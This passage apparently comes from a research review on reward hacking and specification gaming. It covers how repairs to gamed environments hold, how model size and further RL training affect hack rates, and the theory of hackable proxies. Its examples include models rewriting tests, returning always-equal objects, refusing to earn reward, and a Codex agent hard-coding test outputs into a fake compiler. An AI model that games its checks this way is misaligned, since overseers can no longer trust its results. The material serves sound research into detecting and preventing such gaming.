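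The hide-and-seek environment needed more than one repair. At first the playing area had no edges, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Much later in training, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the walls.

Dharna and colleagues write that the StarCraft agents began leaving their zone of control after the designers had patched the shield exploit. But Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, remembers them doing this in the first experiments, before the reward included points for damage. If he is right, the behavior can't have been a response to the shield repair.

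| System | Repair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's walkers | Bodies settle before scoring | Held |
| Sims's swimmers and jumpers | Patches to the simulator | Held |
| Food and poison | Random order | Held |
| NERO robots | Patch to the game engine | Held |
| Soft robots | Three changes to the simulator | Held |
| Pokémon agent | Higher novelty threshold | Held |
| Robot hand | Depth cues for the evaluators | Held |
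| Fusion controller | No access to the auxiliary coils | Held |
| ACES puzzles | Comments hidden from the labelling model | Held |
| Rainbow Teaming | Comparisons instead of a score | Harder to fool |
| Krcah's jumpers | New measure of height | New exploit, no further repair described |
| Ofria's organisms | Random test inputs | New exploit, then a second repair held |
| Carbon atoms | Ban on atoms sharing a point | New exploit, then the project ended |
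| Hide-and-seek | Boundary and penalty | New exploits later in training |
| GenProg | New tests and forbidden behaviours | Held "eventually", number of attempts unknown |
| StarCraft agents | New reward, new boundary rules | Order of events unclear |

In nine of the 16 cases, the first repair held, as far as the accounts show. So people who say the designer could just close the loophole are often right about that particular loophole.

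### Why the gap counts as a cause

The repairs changed the specification but left the learner and the intended task almost the same, and the behaviour changed. This is good evidence that the gap in the specification was a cause of the gaming. Recent work on language models makes a similar comparison by design. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), for example, models trained on coding problems had permission to rewrite the tests in one setting but not in the other.

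Without access to the auxiliary coils, the controller necessarily stopped straining the machine with them. It also still kept the plasma stable, which is more informative. Evidently, it could learn the intended task and had used the coils only because nothing in its objective discouraged this.

The failed repairs may be even better evidence that the exploits depended on the gaps, because the exploits changed to fit each new gap. When Krcah's score depended on the centre of gravity, the exploit was a tower that stood still, but when it depended on the lowest block, the exploit became a pole that turned upside down. Ofria's organisms went from recognising the test to relying on chance to pass it.

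But the gap is only one of the causes, because a system also has to find it. Krcah's first score rewarded towers in every run, but evolution produced them only occasionally. In the Minecraft case, two versions of a model faced the same glitch and only one learned to use it, so the difference came from their earlier training. Since gaming requires both, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it comes from the gap and what percentage from the learner.

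### What these comparisons leave open

None of these accounts reports how often the exploit appeared in repeated runs before and after the repair. Evolution and reinforcement learning both involve chance, so a useless repair can seem to work. If an exploit appears in 30 percent of runs, a researcher who makes a useless repair and reruns the system once has a 70 percent chance of not seeing the exploit. With five reruns, the chance of never seeing it falls to about 17 percent (0.7⁵). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, recommends that reports of reward hacking state the number of independent runs and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. The repair anecdotes are unusual in reporting whether the behaviour persisted, but most don't give the number of runs.

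*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* is the closest thing to a replication. In it, Taylor and Massey describe rebuilding Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 with a commercial physics engine. They scored swimmers on distance travelled, and many populations got stuck on creatures that gave one big push and then drifted to a halt. Sims had apparently avoided this by giving more weight to speed near the end of the trial. Taylor and Massey tried this kind of score too, and it helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck fairly often. Their version also used different body shapes and joints, so we can't tell why the repair worked less well.

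A bad score doesn't fully explain the one-push swimmers either. The score favoured the intended behaviour, since a creature that kept pushing would have gone further, but repeated pushing couldn't easily evolve from a single push. Taylor and Massey suspected that longer trials might have helped, though they would have taken more computing time.

Other creatures started the trial folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey instead tried measuring how far the body part that moved least had travelled. They thought a careful enough score could presumably rule out every unwanted behaviour, but writing one that detailed would defeat much of the purpose of their system, which was to produce creatures from a simple description of what they wanted.

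All the researchers in the table chose their repairs after seeing the exploit. Their success shows that they understood what had gone wrong, which is easier than predicting it. Sometimes they changed several things at once, as with the soft robots, so we don't know which change mattered.

The stories also make repair look more reliable than it is because of where they end. Researchers repair a system until its behaviour looks right, then mostly stop checking it. Unless they give up first, as the physicists did, the last repair in a story always appears to have worked. If the system later found a less obvious exploit, nobody may have noticed.

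The systems in Lehman and colleagues' repair stories were all small. Neither collection has a case where researchers closed the same gap for a small and a large model, so we can't determine from these repairs whether size affects how often a system finds another gap.

### Does repeated repair eventually work?

A repair can lead to a new exploit by creating a flaw, as Krcah's second score did, or by exposing one that already existed. The carbon model's second flaw was probably there from the start, but before the repair the search could score well without it by putting every atom at one point.

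A simple model shows why the difference matters. Suppose a specification starts with K gaps that the learner will eventually find, and each repair closes one gap but creates m new ones on average. If m is below 1, the expected number of repairs is

K / (1 − m).

If each repair creates m new gaps on average, a system that starts with five gaps needs five repairs when m = 0, an average of ten when m = 0.5, and an average of 50 when m = 0.9. When m is 1 or more, the expected number is infinite. The anecdotes suggest that m was well below 1 for small simulated systems, although the way they end would make m look low whatever its true value.

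In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) kept making repairs for much longer. They trained a language model to write high-scoring strategies in simulated rule systems, some of which they based on real regulations with the later amendments removed. Whenever the model found a loophole, another rule was added to close it, and strategies that broke the new rule got no reward. They continued for 100 rounds in five of these systems. In most of the five, the best scores came early, but the model was still finding loopholes at the end. Liu and colleagues conclude that the process doesn't settle down.

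Many of the later loopholes seem to have been reworded versions of earlier ones. Many patches restricted how a strategy was worded but left its mechanism unchanged. In the systems for drug patents and credit cards, the model kept the same basic trick and reworded it to fit each new rule. A count of loopholes will keep rising under such patches even if there is only one underlying flaw. The experiment shows that superficial repairs can go on indefinitely, but it doesn't show that better repairs would do the same.

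It may be more useful to ask how much an exploit still gains. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, measured this for rubrics, which are lists of points for grading answers to open-ended questions. One model wrote an answer designed to score well while being as useless as possible, and also wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The exploit's lead is

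lead = (score of the useless answer) − (score of the honest answer).

The system revised the rubric and attacked it again unless the honest answer won by at least 0.20. After the first patch during training, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84 percent). But among the revisions the system adopted before training, the attacker's average lead fell from 0.43 to 0.01.

The lead fell partly because the system adopted a revision only if a new attack had a smaller lead than the old one. Some revisions will have passed this check because the second attack happened to be weak. Most of the repaired rubrics remained exploitable, but the repairs still seem to have helped in training. On a test of medical questions, a model that Dai and colleagues trained with the attack-and-repair step scored 0.533, compared with 0.506 for one trained without it.

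There is also a mathematical result with a more modest goal than removing every gap. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a hand-written proxy reward and add a learned correction to it. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward, compare its behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy, and use human preferences between the two to update the correction. Let π be the trained policy, π_ref the reference policy and T the true reward. They prove that if π is the same in two successive rounds, then

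T(π) ≥ T(π_ref).

If the policy hasn't changed, the corrected reward already accounts for how people compared that policy with the reference, and the policy is the best one possible under that reward. If people had preferred the reference, the correction would have lowered the policy's reward and training would have moved to a different policy.

The theorem doesn't establish that the policy will ever stop changing. It assumes that training finds the best policy for each corrected reward, and that people's preferences are free of errors and follow a particular rule. A policy can also be better than a poor reference while still exploiting a gap.

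Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, using the true reward to generate the preferences. In one, the original reward was the average speed of traffic on a highway, and the self-driving cars had learned to block the on-ramp so that no other cars could merge. The repaired rewards produced better policies than the reference in all four tasks. When they trained for longer on the finished rewards, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic task and a pandemic lockdown task. Performance eventually got worse in a task on giving insulin to diabetes patients, so a repair that works for one amount of training may fail with more training.

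## Does a larger model game its objective more or less when the rest is held fixed?

The repair stories do not answer this question. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) were the first to test it systematically, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*.

They used four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these simulations and paired each proxy with a true reward. They varied the width and depth of the neural networks, so that the largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

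| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward as networks grew | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No drop | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Dropped | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Dropped | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Dropped | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No drop | No |
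| COVID | No political cost | Dropped | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No drop | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No drop | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Dropped | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five it fell abruptly at some network size, and the behaviour changed visibly at the same point. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. It matters for safety testing because a developer who had tried only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of the drop.

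One of the four is the on-ramp trick that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later repaired. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Large ones stopped their cars on the ramp. For example, suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 drive at 27 metres per second. If it stays put, the other 19 drive at 30 and the average over all 20 is 28.5, so the reward is higher. Over a stretch of 2.7 kilometres, merging gives everyone a commute of 100 seconds. If the car instead waits ten minutes on the ramp, the average commute rises to 120 seconds.

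Two of the five drops are less clearly examples of gaming. In the COVID simulation, large networks tightened restrictions earlier than small ones, and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes a penalty for the political damage of restricting people who can't yet see an outbreak. In the insulin simulation, large networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin, which cost the patient more overall. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so each visit avoided would pay for about 4,200 units. In both cases the larger network was better at maximizing the reward it was given, and a different designer might have been pleased with the result. Krakovna's rule about "clearly hacks" would probably exclude both cases.

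In one version of Riverraid, larger networks earned more of both the proxy reward and the true reward. The proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score, which comes partly from destroying enemies. Larger networks usually steered better. They shot less but survived much longer, and they earned points from the checkpoints they passed. Even here, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock ran.

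### Other ways to make an agent more capable

A network with more parameters isn't always more capable, so Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

Under the Riverraid reward that put too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward at first rose along with the proxy, but fell with further training. Using larger networks had caused no such drop under this reward.

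To vary precision, they rounded each car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size. Finer steps lowered the true reward and left the proxy about the same. In the COVID simulation, they tested a larger share of the population, which gave the agent more accurate information about the outbreak. The true reward fell slightly, again with no clear change in the proxy. These two results are weaker evidence about gaming, because the more capable agents lost true reward without gaining proxy reward.

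All the networks in these experiments were small by current standards. For the merging task, the policy that Pan and colleagues chose as a trustworthy reference had a single hidden layer of four units, not counting the part that processes the inputs. The experiments therefore compare small systems with very small ones, using compact rewards in narrow environments. Most of the older listed examples are in the same cell of the grid.

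### Language models give opposite answers

Experiments with language models in 2026 extended the range of sizes to billions of parameters, and their results conflict.

In one experiment, researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on programming problems whose automatic tests had several loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with. The reward, environment and training budget were the same for every model size. By the end of training, the hack rate was 8 percent for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 percent for the one with 7 billion and 65 percent for the one with 14 billion. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from two other families ended up at about the same rate as the 7-billion Qwen model, so that rate isn't specific to Qwen.

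Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the reverse. They trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. A much larger model from the same family judged whether each response was a hack, such as a needless refusal or a stock reply that ignored the picture.

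They repeated this with three rewards. The first scored only whether the model answered or refused. The second also gave credit for sharing words with a reference answer. The third added credit for naming things visible in the picture and a penalty for words that appeared in neither the reference answer nor a list of the picture's contents. The table gives the hack rates after training.

| Reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
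|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Plus reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Plus visual evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Yao and colleagues' grid crosses model size with reward, so it can separate the two effects, which the lists of examples can't. Going from 2 to 32 billion parameters cut the hack rate by 57 percent under the first reward, 53 percent under the second and 49 percent under the third, so the proportional benefit of size was similar across rewards. The choice of reward mattered about as much as size. A 4-billion-parameter model with the second reward hacked slightly less than a 32-billion-parameter model with the first.

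The third reward did worse than the second at every size, despite containing more information. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model could collect the extra credit by mentioning objects without using them in its answer. For a different task, reading charts, they added visual evidence to the reward and had a large model judge it, and hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. They conclude that what matters is how reliable the check is, but the task changed too.

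Small differences in the grid mean little because the evaluation had only 320 questions, so the gap between 19.1 and 18.3 percent is about three responses. Most of the improvement under the first reward occurred by 8 billion parameters. The comparison is also imperfect because Yao and colleagues stored only the 2-billion model's weights at lower precision during an early stage of training. That can't explain the fall from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters.

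Training on the first reward was still a poor choice, despite the lower hack rate. At 32 billion parameters, the judge scored 54.9 percent of the responses below the ones the model gave before reinforcement learning, compared with 26.4 percent for the second reward.

### A possible explanation: two skills

The two results may both hold, because larger models tend to be better both at finding exploits and at doing the intended task. If the exploit is hard to find, the hack rate should rise with size, because small models miss it. If the exploit is obvious but small models struggle with the intended task, the hack rate should fall with size, because large models can earn the reward by doing the task.

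A small formula shows how the two combine. Let e be the probability that a model finds the exploit on a given task, and h the probability that it can do the task honestly. Let q be the probability that it cheats even when it could do the task honestly. If finding the exploit and doing the task are independent, and a model that can't do the task always uses an exploit it has found, then

hack rate = e × [(1 − h) + hq].

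If q = 0, a model cheats only when it has to. A small model with e = h = 0.1 then hacks 9 percent of the time, a medium one with e = h = 0.5 hacks 25 percent, and a large one with e = h = 0.9 hacks 9 percent. An experiment would show hacking rising with size if it compared the small and medium models, and falling if it compared the medium and large ones. If q = 0.5, the three rates are 9.5, 37.5 and 49.5 percent, so hacking rises with size across all three models.

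The coding results fit the first half of the explanation. The researchers showed each model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether the solution was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how the cheat worked. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, mostly didn't understand the exploits. It gave clear answers to all three questions for 10 percent of the solutions, compared with 62 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78 percent for the 14-billion-parameter one. These scores come from the end of training, though, so the larger models may have understood the exploits partly because they had been using them.

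For the visual questions, the scoring rule itself supports the second half. Under the first reward, refusing earns +3 on a risky question and −1.5 on a harmless one, while answering earns −3 and +1.5. If a model thinks that a question has probability p of being risky, refusing pays better when

3p − 1.5(1 − p) > −3p + 1.5(1 − p),

which simplifies to p > 1/3. In the training data, 36 percent of the questions were risky. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would therefore earn slightly more by refusing everything (about +0.12 per question) than by answering everything (−0.12). The reward also deducts 0.01 for every word. If an answer is 100 words longer than a refusal, the threshold falls from 33 to 22 percent.

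Refusing takes almost no skill, so even the smallest model can find that exploit. A model that recognises a picture as harmless earns more by answering than by refusing. A larger model is presumably better at recognising harmless pictures, though Yao and colleagues don't report this skill separately.

Yao and colleagues also ran a stress test that rewards refusals instead of honest work. The reward was +5 for one exact refusal sentence, +1 for other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a deduction for long replies. Since the exploit is a single sentence and honest work earns nothing, the two-skills explanation predicts that size should make little difference. From 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hack rate changed little under two of the three training algorithms, staying between 48 and 53 percent under GRPO and at 67 to 68 percent under RLOO. Under the third,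 DAPO, it fell from 67.2 to 45.5 percent. Yao and colleagues think DAPO's limits on each training update help larger models keep some variety in their replies. The two-skills explanation doesn't account for the DAPO result, and the effect of size evidently depends on the training algorithm too.

Pan's simulations give this explanation mixed support. The COVID case fits well, since acting before an outbreak becomes visible takes more skill than reacting to it. Riverraid fits for a different reason: better flying served both rewards, so a skilled agent had little to exploit. The highway case fits poorly, because holding a car still on a ramp looks easier than merging it smoothly, yet small networks merged and large ones stopped. Perhaps a small network could have represented the stopping policy, but training rarely led it there. If so, whether a network finds the exploit also depends on the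 path that training takes, which makes the explanation harder to test.

### Comparisons between finished models

Another approach is to take models that companies have already trained and compare the weaker with the stronger. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this with 30 programming tasks, which range from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. A coding agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests then combine the same features as a real user would. The measure of hacking is

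gap = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, though even the highest-scoring models had some. The models came from different companies and had different training, and some ran in different agent software, so this comparison of general ability can't isolate the effect of model size.

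The measure also favours strong models. Nearly every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap was roughly the share of hidden tests that the agent failed. A model that writes better software will therefore have a smaller gap, even if no model is trying to game the tests. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together, which they say wasn't deliberate hacking. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its grouping feature couldn't find columns that its joining feature had created.

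SpecBench fits the honest-task half of the explanation, but its design nearly guarantees that. Its most striking real exploit fits the other half. OpenAI's Codex agent, asked to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each answer and printed it, passing 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the search procedure around the agent kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A weak model might not have thought of the table, and a much stronger one might have written a compiler good enough to compete with it.

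The text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* allow a closer comparison, between GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. In games with a planted software bug, the smaller model exploited the bug in 40 percent of runs and the larger one in 28 percent. Each model played five games five times, so the difference is 10 runs against 7, which could easily be chance. In games with the solution in a hidden file, neither model ever read the file. The smaller model had more to gain from reading it, since it won only 34 percent of these games, compared with 60 percent for the larger one. Either it never found the file, or it found the file and left it unread even when it was losing. If it did find the file, the formula's assumption that a model always uses an exploit when it can't do the task is wrong.

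### More training at the same size

Capability may also come from training, so we can compare models that have the same number of parameters but different training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models. The second model in each pair was made from the first by further reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers, which taught it to reason at length before responding. One pair was Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, which both have 32 billion parameters.

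The eight test settings gave the models chances to game their tasks, for instance by logging an invalid sale to reach a quota or inventing a summary of an article whose file was empty. In all four pairs, the model with further training gamed its task more often, with relative increases ranging from 32 to 170 percent. The smallest increase was for OLMo 3, whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models, including QwQ and DeepSeek R1. The next smallest was 56 percent. OLMo 3's further training also included a stage of training on preferences between answers, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of its 32 percent increase.

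These comparisons show that gaming can more than double while size stays the same, though they don't rule out an effect of size. Any difference in gaming between an older, smaller model and a newer, larger one is therefore probably due in part to factors other than size.

The two-skills explanation accounts for part of the increase. Averaged over models, the rate rose by 301 percent in the three coding settings and by 43 percent in the five others. A model needs some ability to game the coding settings at all. Some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the data-entry task to reach the exploit. In the other two coding settings, one of the tests expects a wrong answer, and a program counts as gaming only if it passes every test. A model usually has to solve most of the problem to do that, so better programming alone would raise the rate.

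Skill is a less convincing explanation for the 43 percent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose exploits that don't require strong abilities, so that they could compare models of very different strength. In one setting, the model is told that the grader will reward a wrong multiple-choice answer, and it only has to pick that answer. A rise in settings like this looks more like a change in q, the tendency to cheat when an honest answer is available. Training may have rewarded similar exploits or taught a general habit of reasoning about scores. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the training environments.

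They also varied how much a model reasons before it answers, which doesn't change its parameters. All six models they tested this way gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, though for three of them the margins of error overlapped. But the two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with any amount of it.

More search can have a similar effect. An earlier version of the SpecBench study, reproduced in its appendix, had three frontier models speed up small programs for graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each program ran on its own, while the researchers also measured whether it sped up the training of a whole neural network. The success rate on the first measure was 26.4 points higher than on the second after 10 steps of search, and 57.8 points higher after 100. Most of the real improvements seem to have come in the early steps, while later steps increasingly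 produced changes that helped only the visible score.

### Size, starting habits and chance

An experiment with an arithmetic game shows that a model's training history can easily hide the effect of its size. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of numbers and a target, and asked for a formula that reaches the target using each number once. The models could also edit the problem file and the test file. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The other six got better at the game.

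Khalifa and colleagues then gave the six honest models about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model before the reinforcement learning. About 1.2 percent of the examples contained cheating. Size now appeared to matter, though not for every model. The Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached peak hack rates of 80 to 90 percent, while models with 3 and 4 billion stayed below 20 percent. Llama 3.1, also with 8 billion parameters, stayed near zero.

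Three models of about 3 billion parameters then received a smaller set of 2,000 examples with more cheating in it. With cheating in 5 to 20 percent of the examples, Llama 3.2 3B ended up hacking about 80 percent of the time. The small models could already cheat and had mostly needed more demonstrations. Someone who ran only the version with 1.2 percent cheating would have concluded that small models resist hacking.

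The form of the cheating fits the two-skills explanation better than the rates do. The 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat without examples did so by changing the target to a number it could reach. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote the test so that it always passed, as its examples had shown. Khalifa and colleagues also observed that some models turned to cheating when their honest performance stopped improving, as one would expect if the honest task was the obstacle. Other models gave up correct solutions they had learned to find, so the honest task was not the obstacle for them.

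Chance is also a problem. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on coding problems with known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts are hacks. Onset varied considerably between runs with the same settings. When they used five runs to predict the median onset of five more with the same settings, they were off by 24 percent on average. An experiment with one run per size could easily mistake this variation for an effect of size.

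Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns from a few real runs how rewarded behaviours spread during training. They fitted it to runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when the 4-billion-parameter model would start to hack, given that model's behaviour before training. Across eight training set-ups, its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3 percent on average, a smaller error than that of estimates from five real runs. This suggests that hacking spreads in a similar way at both sizes, and that much of the difference between them comes from how each model behaves before training. In some of their comparisons, though, a model with a higher initial hack rate took longer to reach onset.

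### What this means for the claim that gaming grows with capability

It isn't safe to extend a trend in reward hacking from particular exploits and tasks to all others. Pan and colleagues did this when they expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as developers put more resources into training, unless someone found countermeasures. A reader who knew only Yao's grid would have predicted the opposite by the same reasoning.

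The evidence that further reinforcement learning increases gaming is more consistent than the evidence on size. In all four pairs of models, the one with further reinforcement learning gamed more, in settings that mostly differed from its training. Companies tend to increase size and training together, so newer models could game more often even if size alone made no difference or slightly reduced gaming. That combined effect may be what matters for forecasting how next year's models will behave, but it would mislead someone deciding whether a small model is the safer choice.

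Krakovna and colleagues argue that a strong algorithm finds intricate solutions that a weak one misses. This argument covers only the first of the two skills, and it should hold best where the exploits are intricate. Repairs may leave exploits that are harder to find, because developers are likely to notice and close the obvious loopholes first. If the two-skills explanation is right, increasing model size should raise hacking more in a heavily repaired environment than in a new one.

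Greater skill may also reduce cheating only temporarily. A model that can do a task has less reason to cheat on it, but developers then move on to harder tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the same model usually hacked more as the game got harder. A large model on a hard task could have as much reason to cheat as a small model on an easy one, while knowing more ways to do it.

A larger model might game fewer of its tasks but with more sophisticated exploits, which a smaller model could never have found and a reviewer is less likely to notice. Yao's hack rates would fall in this case, which would look like an improvement, because they count a needless refusal and an elaborate deception equally.

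One could test the explanation directly by training one family of models at several sizes, with repeated runs, in four versions of the same environment. The versions would pair an exploit that is either obvious or hard to find with an honest task that is either easy for every model or too hard for the small ones. The hack rate should fall most steeply with size when the exploit is obvious and only the large models can do the task. It should rise with size when the exploit is hard to find and most of the models can't do the task. If it rose or fell by the same amount in all four versions, the explanation would be wrong.

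## Does a more detailed or learned reward prevent gaming?

When a robot arm turns a Lego brick upside down instead of stacking it, the problem is an inaccurate reward. An accurate reward ranks the behaviours that a system could produce in the same order as the true reward does. Adding more terms to the reward, or using a model trained on human judgements, does not necessarily make it more accurate.

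A very short reward can be accurate. Designers can give a Go program 1 point for a win and 0 for a loss, and if the program implements the rules correctly, a high score means it plays as they intended. Krakovna and colleagues use AlphaGo's move 37 as their example of what an inventive system does when its specification is correct.

The Lego reward, as the list describes it, was about as short. It was based on the height of the red brick's bottom face, and only counted while the arm wasn't touching the brick, so holding the brick in the air got no reward. If the two bricks are equally tall, stacking the red brick on the other and turning it over on the table both raise its bottom face by the height of one brick. Both then get the same reward, and turning the brick over is much easier.

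The fuller task description given earlier would make this reward both longer and more accurate, so readers could easily mistake the added length for the cause of any improvement. But extra terms can also do harm. When Yao and colleagues added credit for visual evidence, hack rates rose at every model size.

### The learned rewards on the list

In six entries on Krakovna's list, a system fooled a learned reward or a human judge: four Atari games, the goal classifiers and the simulated hand.

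Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained reward models for nine games, including the four on the list. An annotator watched two clips of play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the one closer to the intended goal. A neural network then learned to give each screen a reward such that the totals predicted these choices:

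P(annotator prefers A to B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)],

where R_A and R_B are the predicted rewards added up over each clip. If R_A is larger by 1, the predicted chance that the annotator prefers A is 73 percent. The agent that played the game learned from these predicted rewards and from human demonstrations, and never received the game's own score.

In most of the experiments, the annotator was a program that compared clips using the game's real score. A reward model trained this way can still be wrong, because a few thousand short clips show only a small part of what can happen in a game. Lasting reward hacking appeared only when Ibarz and colleagues stopped collecting new comparisons and trained an agent against a frozen reward model. They usually kept collecting comparisons of clips of the agent's latest behaviour, so the reward model could be trained on the agent's exploits.

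A goal classifier estimates from an image the probability that a task is complete, and the robot's reward is the logarithm of that probability. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain that a robot can exploit such a classifier by reaching situations unlike any in its training images, where it may wrongly classify the task as complete. The severity of the problem depends on which examples of failure were used to train the classifier. To prevent it from the start, designers would need examples of failure from every situation the robot could reach.

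Singh and colleagues repaired the classifier during training by asking a person to label some of the robot's images. They chose the images that the classifier rated most likely to show success. Training pushes the robot towards high scores, so the harmful errors are failures that the classifier rates highly. With 25 to 75 such questions per run, a real robot learned to put books on a shelf, drape cloth and push a mug onto a coaster. The common method of asking about the images on which the classifier is least certain didn't work well.

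The case of the hand that hovered in front of the camera differs because the human judgements themselves were wrong. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have trained the reward model to make the same mistake more reliably.

All six entries show that gaming doesn't require a compact formula. They also suggest that a learned reward can go wrong because the judgements it learns from are flawed or because it extends those judgements badly to new situations.

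### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), discussed earlier under its other title, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, develops a theory of unhackable rewards. A proxy and a true reward are a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

The paper gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each of which its owner values at 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never scores one set of rooms above another that the owner values more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

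Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for every room, but the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. This proxy is also unhackable, because the owner values any two rooms more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, however, the attic and bedroom together score higher on the proxy than the kitchen alone, even though the owner values them at only 2.5. The proxy's formula is the same in both cases, so its length can't determine whether it is safe.

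These guarantees depend on the robot having only eight options, one for each set of rooms. In the earlier example, the owner values every room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom. If the robot can also act at random, it could clean the attic half of the time and do nothing otherwise. The proxy scores this higher than always cleaning the kitchen (0.5 against 0), but the owner prefers the kitchen (1 against 0.5).

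The general theorem works in a similar way. A policy's expected total reward is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F_π(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F_π(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies. Each reward then has one uphill direction, which is the same everywhere. If the policies fill a region of this space and the two rewards have even slightly different uphill directions, some small step goes up on the proxy and down on the true reward. Considering only policies that the proxy rates as nearly optimal doesn't avoid the problem, because they also fill a region.

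A finite set of policies may not contain the policy that such a step would lead to, so other unhackable pairs can exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects Skalse and colleagues' theorem about finite policy sets by adding the condition that the policies' points must not all lie on one line. Along a line, two rewards either agree completely or disagree completely, unless one of them is constant.

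The theory assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that doesn't depend on history. Its definition of an unhackable reward is also very strict. A dishwashing reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change while washing fewer dishes, although training on that reward would hardly ever find such a policy. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

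*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition of reward hacking, which covers both hand-written and learned rewards. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for that proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

A proxy can meet this less strict definition even if it is wrong in only one state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a large reward M whenever it reaches a goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct everywhere except in one state on the way to the goal, where it gives a reward of M/20. An agent that stays in that state receives M/20 at every step, which is more than it could average by going to the goal, so the best policy under the proxy never tries to reach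 the goal.

### Leaving things out

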